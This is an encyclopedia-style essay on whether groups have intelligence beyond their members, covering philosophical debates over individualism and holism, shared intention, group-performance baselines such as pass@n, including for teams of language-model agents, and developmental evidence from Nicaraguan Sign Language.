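# Collective intelligence and individual minds: is the group more than the sum of its members?

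## What the dispute is about

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or act adaptively through its members' interactions or pooled contributions. Juries, ant colonies, research teams and teams of AI programs all have it to some degree. Few people doubt that groups do things their members cannot do alone, but theorists disagree about whether such a group has an intelligence of its own, whether individual minds depend on groups or the reverse, and whether an account of the members and their interactions leaves anything out. The usual slogan, that the group is "more than the sum of its parts", covers at least three separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

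### A ship fixes its position

A large ship entering harbour has to establish its position every few minutes. Edwin Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied how a navigation team does this aboard a US Navy helicopter carrier he calls the Palau. Charles Bazerman describes the routine in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996) on the book. Up to ten people take part, and they usually repeat the cycle every three minutes. On a signal over the intercom, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks and report each one's bearing, or compass direction. A recorder on the bridge logs the bearings and reads them aloud. A plotter draws them as three lines on the chart, and the ship lies within the small triangle where the lines cross. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, the team compares the result with radar and other readings, and the navigator and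 an assistant supervise. No one on the team is aware of everything going on at any given moment.

One question about what exists is whether anything on that bridge, apart from the people, knows the ship's position. Someone who answers yes may hold that the team is a group agent, meaning a group that forms its own beliefs and goals and acts on them. Questions about whether individuals or communities come first also belong here, such as whether sailors could have minds without a community around them.

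Suppose a fix comes out half a mile wrong. One explanation is that the sailor on the port side misread his scale. Another is that the two sailors' reports overlapped on the intercom, as any two people's reports would have in those posts under that procedure. The dispute here is about explanation, and whether the second account, which refers to posts and procedures, is only shorthand for a longer story about particular people.

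Then there is performance. Does the team navigate better than its members would apart, and if so, better than which of them, doing what?

Whether a group has a mind and whether it outperforms its members are separate questions. Someone who thinks talk of team minds is a figure of speech can still agree that the team navigates better than any sailor in it, and someone who believes in group minds can think most of them are unintelligent. Hutchins treats the navigation team as a cognitive system in its own right, but he denies that two heads are always better than one, and he concluded from his computer simulations that more communication is not always better either. His reviewers drew different conclusions from the same ship. Bazerman granted that the sailors have representations in their heads but held that much of the work goes on outside them. Bruno Latour, in the same symposium, took the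 lesson to be that cognition "has nothing to do with minds nor with individuals". Both had the same evidence about the bearings, log and chart, so more facts about navigation would probably not have settled the matter.

### Fixing, depending and emerging

Ontological individualism is the view that facts about individuals and their relations fix all the social facts. Philosophers often explain "fix" in terms of supervenience. A-properties supervene on B-properties if "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference" (*Supervenience*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The entry's example is a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same shapes as the original, because shape supervenes on the arrangement of molecules, but it does not have the same author, because authorship also depends on the canvas's history.

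Groups raise the same issue about what to include in the base. Two ships' crews could match person for person in skill and knowledge, yet if only one had a working intercom, only that crew could complete a position fix in three minutes. So a group's abilities do not supervene on its members taken individually. They may still supervene on the members together with their relations (and, on a ship, their equipment). Ontological individualists need only this wider claim, so an objection that ignores relations does not refute their view.

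The same group-level state can also arise from many different arrangements of members, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Other sailors, sighting other landmarks, could have put the same cross on the chart. Supervenience allows this, since it requires only that the position on the chart cannot differ without some difference at the lower level. Multiple realisation is one reason a group-level explanation might be useful even if individuals determine everything about the group, because a list of what each sailor did may obscure the feature that all the successful arrangements share.

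Supervenience does not settle what depends on what. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes it as a pattern of covariation, and records a long-standing worry that such a pattern may only indicate a relation of determination without being one. Philosophers now tend to speak of grounding instead, where one fact holds because another does. One thing is ontologically prior to another if the second depends on the first for its existence or nature, and not the other way round, as a knot depends on its rope. Those who put the collective first, as Émile Durkheim did in sociology, can accept that a crew consists of sailors and cannot exist without them, and still say that the sailors' capacity to think owes its nature to a community.

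Methodological individualism is the rule that social scientists should explain social events by the actions and attitudes of individuals, as Max Weber wanted sociology to do. It does not follow from ontological individualism. Someone could accept that individuals and their relations fix every fact about a bank run and still doubt that the best way to explain the run is person by person. Holism, in the broad sense, is the view that some facts about individuals, or some explanations, depend irreducibly on the social whole.

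"Emergence" has caused more confusion than any of these. A whole has an emergent property if its parts lack that property, but this definition alone is very easy to meet. In his notebook entry *Emergent Properties*, Cosma Shalizi points out that pressure and volume are emergent if one counts only the properties of the parts and leaves out their relations, and he asks why that should matter. The idea is significant only if the property can't be deduced even when the relations are included.

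According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, C. D. Broad in 1925 called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could "even in theory" deduce it from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. The entry notes that Broad, oddly, used a test of what people could know to mark a difference in what exists. Emergence is now called weak if the property follows from the parts and their interactions, and strong if it does not. Jessica Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, draws a related line between Weak emergence, which is compatible with physicalism (the view that everything is at bottom physical), and Strong emergence, which is not.

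Hutchins writes that, "depending on their organization", groups must have cognitive properties "not predictable from a knowledge of the properties of the individuals". Most of his book explains how the organisation produces the result, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. The fix is a case of weak emergence and does not require the strong kind, because the triangle follows from the bearings, the chart and the order of the messages.

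### Pettit's two distinctions

The philosopher Philip Pettit showed that people often treat two separate choices as one when they argue about whether to side with the individual or with society. Daniel Little (2023), in *Atomism versus holism in social ontology*, traces this point to a 1992 essay by Pettit and Frank Jackson, who thought the two distinctions were quite different and commonly conflated. Pettit developed the distinctions in his book *The Common Mind* (1993).

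Individualists and collectivists, in Pettit's sense, disagree about whether social forces override individual agency. Naval regulations, rank and drill, for example, shape nearly everything a sailor does at his post. A collectivist thinks such forces can defeat or bypass the sailor's own beliefs and desires, so that the ordinary picture of him as someone acting for reasons is at least partly false. An individualist thinks that picture is still correct, because the regulations work through what the sailor believes, wants and fears.

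Atomists and holists disagree about a separate question, whether a person could think at all without social relations. In Little's summary, atomists hold that a person's beliefs and rationality are fundamentally independent of the other people in his or her groups. Holists deny this. On their view, the sailor's ability to have the thought "that tower bears north-east" depends on his relations to other people, and a human being who had never had any such relations would lack such thoughts. This sense of "holism" is narrower than the one above, since it concerns thinking and implies no rule about how to explain social events.

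Because the disputes are independent, there are four positions. Pettit's own is holistic individualism. It holds that people need one another in order to think, and that once they can think, no social force overrides their agency. These claims are consistent. Evidence that children become thinkers only through other people does not show that society controls adults, and evidence that adults act for their own reasons does not show that they could have learned to reason alone. *The Common Mind* makes room in social science for structural explanation alongside explanation by rational choice, and it raises serious doubts about political theories that start from atomistic persons making a contract.

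Neither distinction settles whether the navigation team is itself an agent. A holistic individualist could accept or deny that it is, and neither answer would establish how well the team performs compared with its own members.

### What counts as the sum

Whether a group is more than the sum of its members depends on what the group is compared with, and *Key defining concepts* (Boucher, Hallin and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions of collective intelligence that do not agree on a comparison. Hiltz and Turoff (1978) required a group decision at least as good as any single member's. James Surowiecki, in his 2004 book on the wisdom of crowds, said that groups are often smarter than the smartest people in them. Malone and Bernstein (2015) required only that individuals act collectively "in ways that seem intelligent", without specifying a comparison. Landemore and Elster's 2012 volume treats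 collective intelligence as an emergent phenomenon that cannot be traced simply to individual minds, which is more a claim about existence or explanation than about performance.

For problems with a right answer, researchers usually compare a group with one of four baselines: the average member, the majority vote, the best member, or the chance that at least one member succeeds alone. These baselines can differ widely. The table shows them for two imaginary groups of four, assuming that members succeed or fail independently and that a vote is right only if at least three members are.

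| Baseline | Four members, each right with probability 0.3 | Members right with probability 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Majority vote | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Best member | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| At least one member right | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Suppose each group, talking together, solves half its problems. Both groups then beat their average member and the vote, but only the group of equals beats its best member. Neither reaches the figure in the last row. Synergy is performance above a stated baseline for the same members working apart, so a report of synergy that does not state the baseline could refer to any of these comparisons. Process loss is the part of a group's potential that it loses through poor coordination or motivation. The mixed group seems to have some, since it would have done better by giving every problem to its best member.

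The vote does so badly here because the members are more often wrong than right. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers the happier case. If each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong on a two-way choice, the majority approaches certainty as the group grows. Below one half the effect reverses. (With many possible answers, a plurality can do much better than 0.08, because wrong votes scatter.)

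The last row comes from a formula that Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, brought to an old experiment by Shaw. Shaw had put groups' success at puzzles down to the members' interaction. Lorge and Solomon pointed out that a group of four might win just because it is more likely to contain somebody who can do the puzzle. If one person succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ members fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so at least one succeeds with probability

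$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and four members, this is $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 0.76. A group could therefore succeed 76% of the time, compared with 30% for an individual, even if discussion only let the person with the answer speak up. Ronald Hoppe, in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, later tested the model in two experiments and used it as a baseline of this kind. AI researchers call the same quantity pass@n, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent attempts is correct.

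Pass@n, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent answers is right, is a hard baseline to beat. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that no rule for picking one of those answers can be right more often, whether it uses a vote, confidence or a judge. A real group may do much worse, because the member with the right answer may keep quiet or the others may not recognise that it is right.

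The formula also holds for only one problem at a time, so $p$ can't be an average over problems of different difficulty. If members have a 0.6 chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, their average is still 0.3. But the probability that at least one of four succeeds, averaged over all the problems, is only 0.49. Putting the average into the formula would give 0.76 and wrongly suggest that the group had underperformed.

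A group can beat pass@n without anything mysterious happening. Lorge and Solomon's other model splits a problem into stages that different members can solve. Suppose there are two independent stages and each member has a 0.55 chance of passing each one. A member working alone then solves the whole problem about 30% of the time. If the group needs only one person to get through each stage, four members succeed about 92% of the time, against 76% for pass@n. Some of those successes come from groups in which nobody could have solved the whole problem. A group can also beat pass@n on a hidden profile, a task whose answer can be found only by combining facts that different members hold. Members working apart may still guess right, so pass@n need not be low, but a group that shares its facts can work out the answer. A score above pass@n is therefore good evidence that something useful passed between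 the members. It isn't evidence of a group mind, since Lorge and Solomon's model produces such a score just by pooling individual abilities.

### Groups of language-model agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It becomes a language-model agent when developers give it a task and tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and let it act, read the results and act again. Several agents in a shared task or environment make up a multi-agent system, or a swarm if there are many and they organise themselves. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) complain that researchers still build, benchmark and worry about AI one model at a time, and they argue that deep discoveries are more likely to come from diverse groups of agents. He et al. study a simpler kind of group, made up of identically equipped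 copies of one model that together give a single answer. The group's organisation is the rule for who writes and reads which messages. For example, the agents might debate, report to a coordinator or post to a common board.

Such groups are convenient for this dispute because an experimenter can run the same agents separately, with the same information, as often as the baseline requires. But agents that talk to each other generate more text, which takes more computation, a complication that studies of human groups could mostly ignore. He and colleagues therefore set $n$ to the number of independent agents that could have run on the tokens the group used (tokens are the word fragments a model writes). If four agents in discussion use as many tokens as six working alone, the fair comparison is pass@6. At $p = 0.3$, pass@4 is 0.76 and pass@6 is 0.88, so a team of four that solves 80% of its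 problems beats the first baseline but not the second.

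## The case for explaining groups by individuals

Methodological individualists want social events explained by people's actions and attitudes. They can accept that human psychology is thoroughly social, whereas atomists try to derive society from people who have no prior ties to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* illustrates the difference with Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine men who had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and unconnected to each other. Max Weber, J. W. N. Watkins, Friedrich Hayek and Jon Elster all defended individualism about explanation, but for different reasons, so an objection to one of those reasons may not apply to the others.

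### Weber on meaningful action

Weber's reason comes from his view of sociology's purpose. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he reserves the word "action" for behaviour to which a person attaches a meaning. In the encyclopedia's example, coughing is mere behaviour, but apologising afterwards is an action. Explaining an action means finding the motive that makes it intelligible. Anyone can see that a man is chopping wood, but explaining why requires finding out whether he is earning a wage, needs fuel or is working off a rage.

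Weber thought that only individual people can be understood through their motives. A physiologist can find regularities in the behaviour of cells but can't ask what a cell meant by its behaviour. Weber accepted that lawyers may treat a corporation as a person with rights and duties, but he said that for sociology there is "no such thing as a collective personality which 'acts'". When a sociologist writes that a state or an army corps did something, the sentence is shorthand for what various people did or might do. So if social science should make events intelligible through motives, and only individuals have motives, social science has to explain events through individuals.

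The *idea* of the state still matters. Judges, officials and ordinary citizens believe that the state exists and that its laws bind them, and Weber thought such beliefs often decisively influence what people do. He even thought that a modern state's existence consists partly of these beliefs. A Weberian explanation can therefore refer freely to the state as something that people believe in and obey.

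The argument depends on the assumption that only individuals have motives. Weber mostly asserts this, and someone who thinks a company can have goals of its own will reject it. The argument also gives no reason to favor explaining a group by its members when nobody can read the members' minds. Weber accepted this for social insects, where he thought a functional account (what each caste of termite does for the colony's survival) was often the best available for the time being.

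### Rock bottom, the woodland path and the mechanism

Watkins, a student of Karl Popper, turned individualism into a general rule in the 1950s. He called full employment a "half-way" explanation of inflation. In a passage that Steven Lukes quotes in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* (1968), Watkins says that economists reach "rock-bottom" only when they have deduced the inflation from statements about individuals' dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations to one another. The individuals can be anonymous and their dispositions typical, so the rule does not require social scientists to study particular people's lives.

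He defended the rule by arguing that either human beings are the only moving agents in history, or some superhuman agents or factors are at work in it. This argument conflates two claims that Leon Goldstein separated in *The Two Theses of Methodological Individualism* (1958), the denial that group minds push people about and the demand that every explanation in social science be individualistic. Few holists believe in group minds, so denying that group minds exist does little to support the demand.

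Watkins also lacked Weber's reason for the rule. Popper gave understanding people's motives no special role in social science, and thought social scientists look for causes and test predictions as physicists do. But then it is unclear why causes at the level of individuals should have priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Lars Udehn, a historian of the doctrine, for the point that being able to explain an event through individuals does not mean one should. A central banker who wants to know whether lower unemployment will raise prices may need only the half-way explanation.

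Hayek kept Weber's reason and added one about the limits of what anybody knows. His best example is a path through a wood. The first walker takes the easiest way and tramples it slightly, which makes the next walker a little more likely to follow. After enough walkers there is a path, though none of them planned it. Hayek thought prices behave similarly. Shoppers and merchants respond to the particular prices in front of them, never to "the inflation rate", and the overall pattern is the unintended result.

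Malt (2016), in *Methodological individualism*, quotes Hayek's call for humility toward processes that are "greater than individual minds". Hayek meant that a process can achieve what no mind could design or understand, not that the process itself has a mind. The woodland path shows why nobody needs to suppose that it does, since the walkers' small decisions account for the path. This is probably individualism's most useful contribution to the debate about collective intelligence, because it blocks the inference from "no member could have done this" to "something other than the members did it". Malt thinks individualism is true in that people's actions ground economic phenomena, but false if it forbids economists to study the whole system directly. One topic he suggests for such study is stigmergy, coordination through traces that people or animals leave in their surroundings, of which the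 woodland path is an example.

Elster wanted social explanations to identify mechanisms. *Nuts and Bolts for the Social Sciences* (1989), in the passage quoted in *Methodological individualism today* (2012), makes the individual action the elementary unit of social life and calls individualism "trivially true". What he opposed helps to explain his confidence. Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, says that Elster and his allies mainly wanted to get rid of certain suspicious explanations, such as laws of history that bypass individuals and functional explanations that give no mechanism. If someone said that a country has public schools because its industry needs trained workers, Elster would ask who noticed the need, what they did about it and why it worked. If nobody can answer, the supply of trained workers is at most a benefit of the schools and does not explain why they exist.

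He was relaxed about ordinary talk of households, firms and nations, which he thought a harmless shorthand or a second-best where data run out.

### A bank run in Coleman's diagram

The sociologist James Coleman drew the individualist pattern of explanation as a diagram in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). The diagram has two social facts at the top, an earlier condition and a later outcome. The explanation goes from the condition down to individuals, across from their situation to their actions, and back up to the outcome. The example below applies this pattern to a run on an imaginary bank.

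1. **Macro condition.** The bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each. It holds $20,000 in cash and has lent out the other $80,000, but if it had to sell those loans in a hurry it would get only half their value. A rumour of losses goes round.
2. **Individual situation.** Each depositor hears the rumour and knows that the bank pays people in the order they arrive. If 20 or fewer withdraw, the cash covers them and those who wait lose nothing. If 60 withdraw, the bank has to sell every loan to pay them, and the other 40 depositors get nothing.
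3. **Individual action.** A depositor who expects a crowd joins the queue.
4. **Macro outcome.** The queue grows, the bank sells its loans at a loss, and it fails, perhaps even though the rumour was false.

Weber recommended a similar method for explaining panics on the stock exchange: first work out what people would have done if they had been entirely rational, then use fear to explain how their actual behavior differed. In this bank, rational behavior is enough to cause a run, because anyone who expects more than 20 withdrawals does best to withdraw too.

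The best practical argument for explaining a social regularity by individuals is that people can then tell when the regularity is likely to stop. A rumour that causes bank failures in one country may do nothing in another where the government guarantees deposits, because a guaranteed depositor loses nothing by waiting. Reasoning about individual depositors explains this exception and could have predicted it before anybody had seen one. A holist might prefer to go straight along the top of the diagram, from rumours to bank failures, but that route doesn't explain the exception.

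Predicting what a group will do from facts about its members is harder than it looks. Mark Granovetter worked through a case in 1978 that can be adapted to the bank. Suppose each of 100 depositors has a threshold, the number of others they must see withdraw before they do the same. One depositor has a threshold of zero, another has a threshold of one, and so on up to 99. The first withdraws, the second follows, and eventually all 100 have withdrawn. But if the depositor with a threshold of one is replaced by someone with a threshold of two, the first person withdraws and nobody follows. The two groups are almost identical and have nearly the same average threshold, but only the original group destroys the bank.

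Individualists can fairly say that only an account of the particular depositors explains the difference. Holists can reply that the decisive fact was a gap in the distribution, and a distribution isn't a property of any single depositor. Both are right. Most individualists already accept facts about relations between people, so they can accept the gap too.

### Intending together

Nobody queuing in a bank run wants the run to happen. But two people painting a house together seem to share one intention, and it is less obvious that an individualist can say where that intention is. Michael Bratman and John Searle both locate it in the minds of individuals.

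In Bratman's account, which he developed in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) and *Shared Intention* (1993), Alice and Bill share an intention to paint the house if roughly three things hold:

- Alice intends that they paint the house, and so does Bill.
- Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
- All of this is common knowledge: each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

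Subplans mesh if both can succeed. Alice's and Bill's don't mesh if she insists on red paint and he insists on blue. But if Alice wants cheap paint and Bill wants paint from a particular shop, they can buy that shop's cheapest tin. Their intentions also interlock, meaning that each person intends the other's intention to help bring about the activity. This rules out Bratman's case in which two people each intend that they go to New York together, and each plans to bring it about by throwing the other into the boot of a car. Bratman describes the activity in neutral terms to avoid assuming cooperation in the definition of it, so "they paint the house" could also be true of two people who ignored each other.

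In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), Searle argued that "we intend" cannot be analysed into "I intend" plus beliefs about other people. He imagined business-school graduates who have all learned that each person helps humanity most by pursuing his own selfish interests. Each sets out to do this and believes the others will too. They have the same goal and know it, but they are not cooperating. If they had made a pact on graduation day to help humanity through those same selfish careers, they would be cooperating, and Searle concluded that they would then have the further attitude "we intend". He still placed this attitude in each graduate's head, and he required any account of it to be consistent with society consisting only of individuals.

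The example was an objection to an earlier theory, by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, and it is a weaker objection to Bratman's. The graduates without a pact do not adjust their plans to one another or intend the others' intentions to be effective, so Bratman can agree that they share no intention.

Searle and Bratman differ most clearly if Alice is hallucinating and there is no Bill. Searle would say that she we-intends to paint the house, exactly as she would if Bill were there, because we-intending is a new kind of attitude that one person can have alone. Bratman, who uses only ordinary intentions, would say that she intends that they paint it but shares an intention with nobody, because sharing requires a second person whose intention interlocks with hers.

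This creates a problem for each account. Searle leaves it unclear how we-intentions in two separate heads become one joint action, since each person could be wrong about the other. Bratman's conditions seem too demanding for small children, who play together before they understand much about other minds. He can reply that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary for sharing an intention, and that children do it in some simpler way, but he would then need to explain that way. Margaret Gilbert rejects both accounts in favour of a joint commitment that binds the parties to each other. Still, either Searle's or Bratman's account is enough to show that people can think and act as "we" without the word naming a further thinker.

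### Lukes and the cheque

The depositors in the bank run were individuals, but the description of what they did already had a bank in it. Lukes made this into a general objection. He arranged the things one can say about an individual from the least social to the most:

| What one says of a person | What it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Genetic make-up, brain states | Nothing about consciousness or society |
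| Aggression, gratification | Consciousness |
| Cooperation, power, esteem | Some social setting, but no particular institution |
| Cashing a cheque, saluting, voting | Particular kinds of institution |

If individualists allow only the first three rows, Lukes argued, they rule out most of the explanations people give. He borrowed an example in which a Martian watches a man mark a piece of paper that another man has passed him through iron bars. The Martian understands what he saw once he is told that a bank teller is certifying a withdrawal slip. No description in terms of hands, paper and aggression would have helped him. If individualists also allow the fourth row, their rule forbids almost nothing. They may talk about the teller but not the bank, a restriction Lukes called "a futile linguistic purism" because every sentence about the teller presupposes the bank.

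Individualists reply that we can need a word for the bank without needing the bank as a cause in addition to people. A teller's slip counts as a withdrawal because customers, managers and courts will treat it as one, and they will do so because of what other people did and taught them. Watkins said in a note to his essay that the social environment that obstructs a person consists of other people and their habits, loyalties and rivalries, "if we ignore its physical ingredients". Elster made a related point in a passage reproduced on the blog michaelgheller. People have to take the institutions they meet as given, and they easily forget that these result from other people's actions, because "their history is not written on their faces".

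This reply works for the question of what exists, and Lukes had more or less granted it. He wrote that statements about armies are true only in virtue of other statements about soldiers, though he added that facts about soldiers also depend on facts about armies. The reply is weaker as a defence of explaining things wholly by individuals. The people who founded the bank already had courts and money, and the people who set up the courts already had other institutions, so tracing the history backwards never reaches individuals who acted without institutions.

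Few individualists need to go that far. In their published discussion, *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*, Nathalie Bulle and Francesco Di Iorio told Lukes that Weber and the economist Carl Menger had used social terms freely and never wanted to ban them. Lukes agreed. He also finds considerable value in the demand for microfoundations, meaning an account of how individuals produce a large-scale effect, because he thinks it guards against speaking of a class or a culture as if it were an agent. He still objects that individualists largely miss how social facts such as moral norms act on people from within.

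Ylikoski distinguishes three versions of the rule that groups should be explained by individuals. On the strongest, facts about groups and institutions explain nothing. On the middle version, they explain only as placeholders for facts about individuals. On the weakest, they are good explanations as long as someone can supply satisfactory microfoundations. Lukes's cheque example refutes the strongest version but barely counts against the weakest, which also best fits Coleman's diagram.

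The weak version rules out some explanations, although critics complain that it is trivial because anyone sensible would accept it. It excludes the claim that schools exist simply because industry needs them, and it would exclude any account of the bank run in which the market "decided" to punish the bank without anyone in particular doing anything.

### Epstein and the freezers

In *The Ant Trap* (2015), Brian Epstein argues against ontological individualism, the claim about what exists. He thinks philosophers have greatly overestimated the part people play in making up the social world. One of his examples is Starbucks, which involves coffee and espresso machines as well as employees.

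Suppose a café company is barely solvent, and one night its freezers fail and its stock spoils, leaving it with more debts than assets. Every employee, owner and creditor is asleep throughout, with the same beliefs and the same relations to everyone else as the evening before. The company has become insolvent without any change in these people or their relations, which could not happen if facts about people and their relations fixed all the social facts.

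People invented insolvency, but on Epstein's account it doesn't follow that a particular company's insolvency depends on people. His main distinction is between facts that *ground* a social fact, by making it hold in a particular case, and facts that *anchor* the rule for what counts as such a fact. Legislators and courts may have anchored the rule that a company with more debts than assets is insolvent, but this company's debts and its freezer full of spoiled food ground its insolvency tonight.

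A better answer is to widen the base, as Watkins did in 1957 when he listed "physical resources and environment" beside individuals and their beliefs. Once the base includes the freezers, the social facts cannot vary unless the base does. The widened claim still excludes any group spirit beyond people, things and their relations. But it gives people no special position among the things that determine social facts, so "individualism" may not be a good name for it. Explaining the navigation team's work on the Palau also requires the wider base, because a misprinted chart could make the team's position fix wrong even if every sailor thought and did exactly the same things.

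Epstein also argues that facts about a group can depend on people outside it. For instance, whether a court has made a ruling depends partly on the powers that others have given it. Individualists can accommodate this point more easily, because the outsiders are individuals too. It rules out only the narrower claim that a group's decisions depend on nobody but its members.

Even if Epstein is right about what exists, the freezer example does little to undermine individualism about explanation. Suppose the café company closes a month later. The explanation may be that a lender read the accounts and refused a loan, and the directors saw no way to pay the staff. The broken freezers are part of this explanation as a circumstance to which people responded. Weber had already allowed for such circumstances, giving the example of a flood on the North Sea coast that may have set off important migrations.

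Someone can also accept that social facts depend entirely on individuals without accepting that individuals explain them all. *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism, Volume 2* describes Daniel Little's view that individuals' states of mind and behaviour embody all social facts. Little nevertheless thinks that some institutions and systems of rules explain events in their own right, however individuals embody them. A common reason for thinking so is multiple realisation, the idea that individuals can embody the same institution in different ways.

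## The case that the collective comes first

Coleman's diagram of a bank run starts with depositors who can already count money, understand a rumour and guess what other people will do. Those who put the collective first object to starting there, because they think individuals get such abilities from society. They have at least four arguments. Durkheim held that society is a reality in its own right and constrains its members. George Herbert Mead and Lev Vygotsky held that thinking begins between people and that each person then internalises it. Many philosophers use a thought experiment by Tyler Burge to show that what someone thinks depends on how the community uses its words. More recently, some biologists and cognitive scientists have argued that every individual is itself a collective of cells. This last argument does very little to support Durkheim's, though people often treat all these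 arguments as supporting one another.

"First" has several meanings here. A collective has temporal priority over a person if it existed earlier and helped to produce her, as her parents did. It has constitutive priority if she, or her thoughts, could not be what they are without it, even now. A woman standing between two posts is a goalkeeper only because a game is going on around her. What a thing consists of has compositional priority over it, as rope does over a knot. Temporal priority is the weakest of the three, because a daughter can outlive her parents, but a goalkeeper still needs a game and a knot still needs its rope. So even if people learn to think from society, they may not still need it in order to think.

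### Durkheim's social facts

In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), Durkheim defined social facts as ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside the individual and have coercive power over him. A man's duties as a husband or citizen are social facts, because law and custom established them before he took them on. The French language and the currency are also social facts. Durkheim conceded that nobody forced him to speak French to his compatriots, but said that they would not understand him if he didn't. He also said that nothing stopped a manufacturer from using the methods of the previous century, but that doing so would bankrupt him.

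He agreed that society contains nothing but individuals, but argued that it was a separate reality because combining things produces new properties. Bronze is hard, although the copper and tin in it are soft, so its hardness belongs to the combination. In an 1898 essay, he likewise argued that since psychologists did not think they could reduce a person's thoughts to the activity of separate brain cells, they had no grounds for reducing a society's beliefs to the activity of separate minds.

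The bronze example supports less than Durkheim wanted. Bronze resists bending because tin atoms are larger than copper atoms and make it harder for layers of the metal to slide over one another. Its hardness follows from the atoms and their arrangement, so it is only weakly emergent. An ontological individualist can therefore accept everything the example shows.

*Suicide* (1897) contains a more empirical argument. Durkheim observed that a country's suicide rate stayed fairly steady over the years and that the differences between countries persisted, although different people died each year. He took this as evidence of collective forces acting on individuals from outside. But steadiness alone is poor evidence of such forces. If each of 10 million people independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying by suicide in a given year, the expected number of deaths would be 1,000, with a standard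 deviation of about 32, so the total would be between 940 and 1,060 in most years without any collective force.

We still need to explain why the chance of suicide is higher in one country or religious group than in another. Durkheim argued that it depends on how closely people are bound to a family, a church or some other group. He may be right, but being bound to a family is a relation between people, so someone who thinks society consists only of individuals and their relations can give the same explanation.

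Durkheim's claim that the collective comes first is strongest as a claim about time. French existed before every French speaker alive today was born. It doesn't follow that French came before French speakers. Everyone now playing in a century-old orchestra joined after it was founded, but the orchestra has always had players.

A follower of Durkheim could reply that he needs only the point that each newcomer finds language, money and duties already in place. A sociologist who wants to explain people's conduct would then have to begin with those institutions. Like Lukes's cheque, this counts only against individualists who want to start from people without institutions. It also does not show that society overrides anyone's agency, as Pettit's collectivists claim it does. Durkheim's manufacturer has his own reason to buy new machines, because he can see that he will be ruined otherwise.

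### Thinking as a conversation taken inward

Mead and Vygotsky made a claim about minds that Durkheim's argument does not depend on. Their claim belongs to Pettit's other dispute, between atomists and holists.

Mead's account, which his students assembled from lecture notes as *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), begins with a dog fight. One dog gets ready to spring, the other shifts its stance in response, and the first dog adjusts in turn. Mead called this a conversation of gestures, and he thought it could go on without either dog knowing what its movements meant to the other. A person who shouts a warning, by contrast, also hears it and is ready to respond as her listeners do. Mead thought a gesture acquires meaning for the person making it when it prompts the same response in her as in others. He described thinking as this exchange carried on with oneself. A child later learns to take the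 attitude of a whole group, as a baseball player must keep in mind what everyone else on the field will do. Mead called this organised attitude the "generalised other", and he held that a self can arise only from a social process that already exists.

Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who worked in the 1920s and early 1930s, proposed as a general law that every higher mental function appears twice in a child's development, first between people and then within the child. Pointing was one of his examples. A baby tries to grasp an object but can't reach it. His mother treats the movement as a request and hands him the object. In time, he makes the movement as a signal to her.

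Vygotsky also had some experimental evidence. Small children talk to themselves as they play. Jean Piaget had thought this speech faded away as children became more social, but Vygotsky thought it became silent verbal thought. When he made a task harder, for example by leaving out a pencil the child needed, children talked to themselves almost twice as much, which suggests that the talk helped them plan. When he put children among deaf children, or among children who spoke another language, they talked to themselves much less, so the talk was probably not just a private habit.

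Vygotsky's claim is more modest than Mead's. He allowed that infants have simple forms of perception, memory and attention before anyone teaches them anything, and he accepted that apes solve practical problems without language. His law covers only the abilities children build on those simple forms. This makes it easier to test than Mead's claim, but ordinary children acquire language, get older and gain experience of other people all at the same time, so nobody can tell which of these produces the later abilities.

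### A language that schoolchildren made

Events in Nicaragua partly separated these causes. Until the late 1970s, most deaf children there grew up in hearing families in which nobody signed. A school in Managua opened in 1977 with 25 deaf pupils and expanded to 100 in 1979. By 1983, it and a vocational school together had more than 400. The teachers taught lip-reading and Spanish, with little success. But the children gestured to each other on the buses and in the playground, and their gestures grew into a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language. The first cohort had no language to learn, so they made a rudimentary one. Children who arrived later learned it from them and developed it much further. Signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing came fairly late.

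Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared the cohorts to test how people come to understand that others can be mistaken. Most children show this understanding by age four or five. In 2001 the researchers tested eight first-cohort and ten second-cohort signers. The first cohort were adults with more years of social experience. If social experience is enough, they should have done at least as well as the younger signers. If people also need a rich enough language, the younger signers should have done better.

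In one task, participants described short videos chosen to bring out talk about mental states, and the researchers looked at whether they used signs such as "think" and "know". The other task needed very little language. As Scientific American described it, participants saw pictures in which two boys put a toy under a bed, then one boy left and the other moved the toy. Participants then picked one of two endings, in which the first boy came back and looked for the toy either where he had left it or where the other boy had moved it.

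*False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011) reports that only people who used signs for mental states passed the picture task, and that everyone who passed belonged to the younger, second cohort. When Pyers and Senghas retested most of the participants in 2003, many of the older signers had learned signs for mental states, apparently from mixing with younger ones, and now passed.

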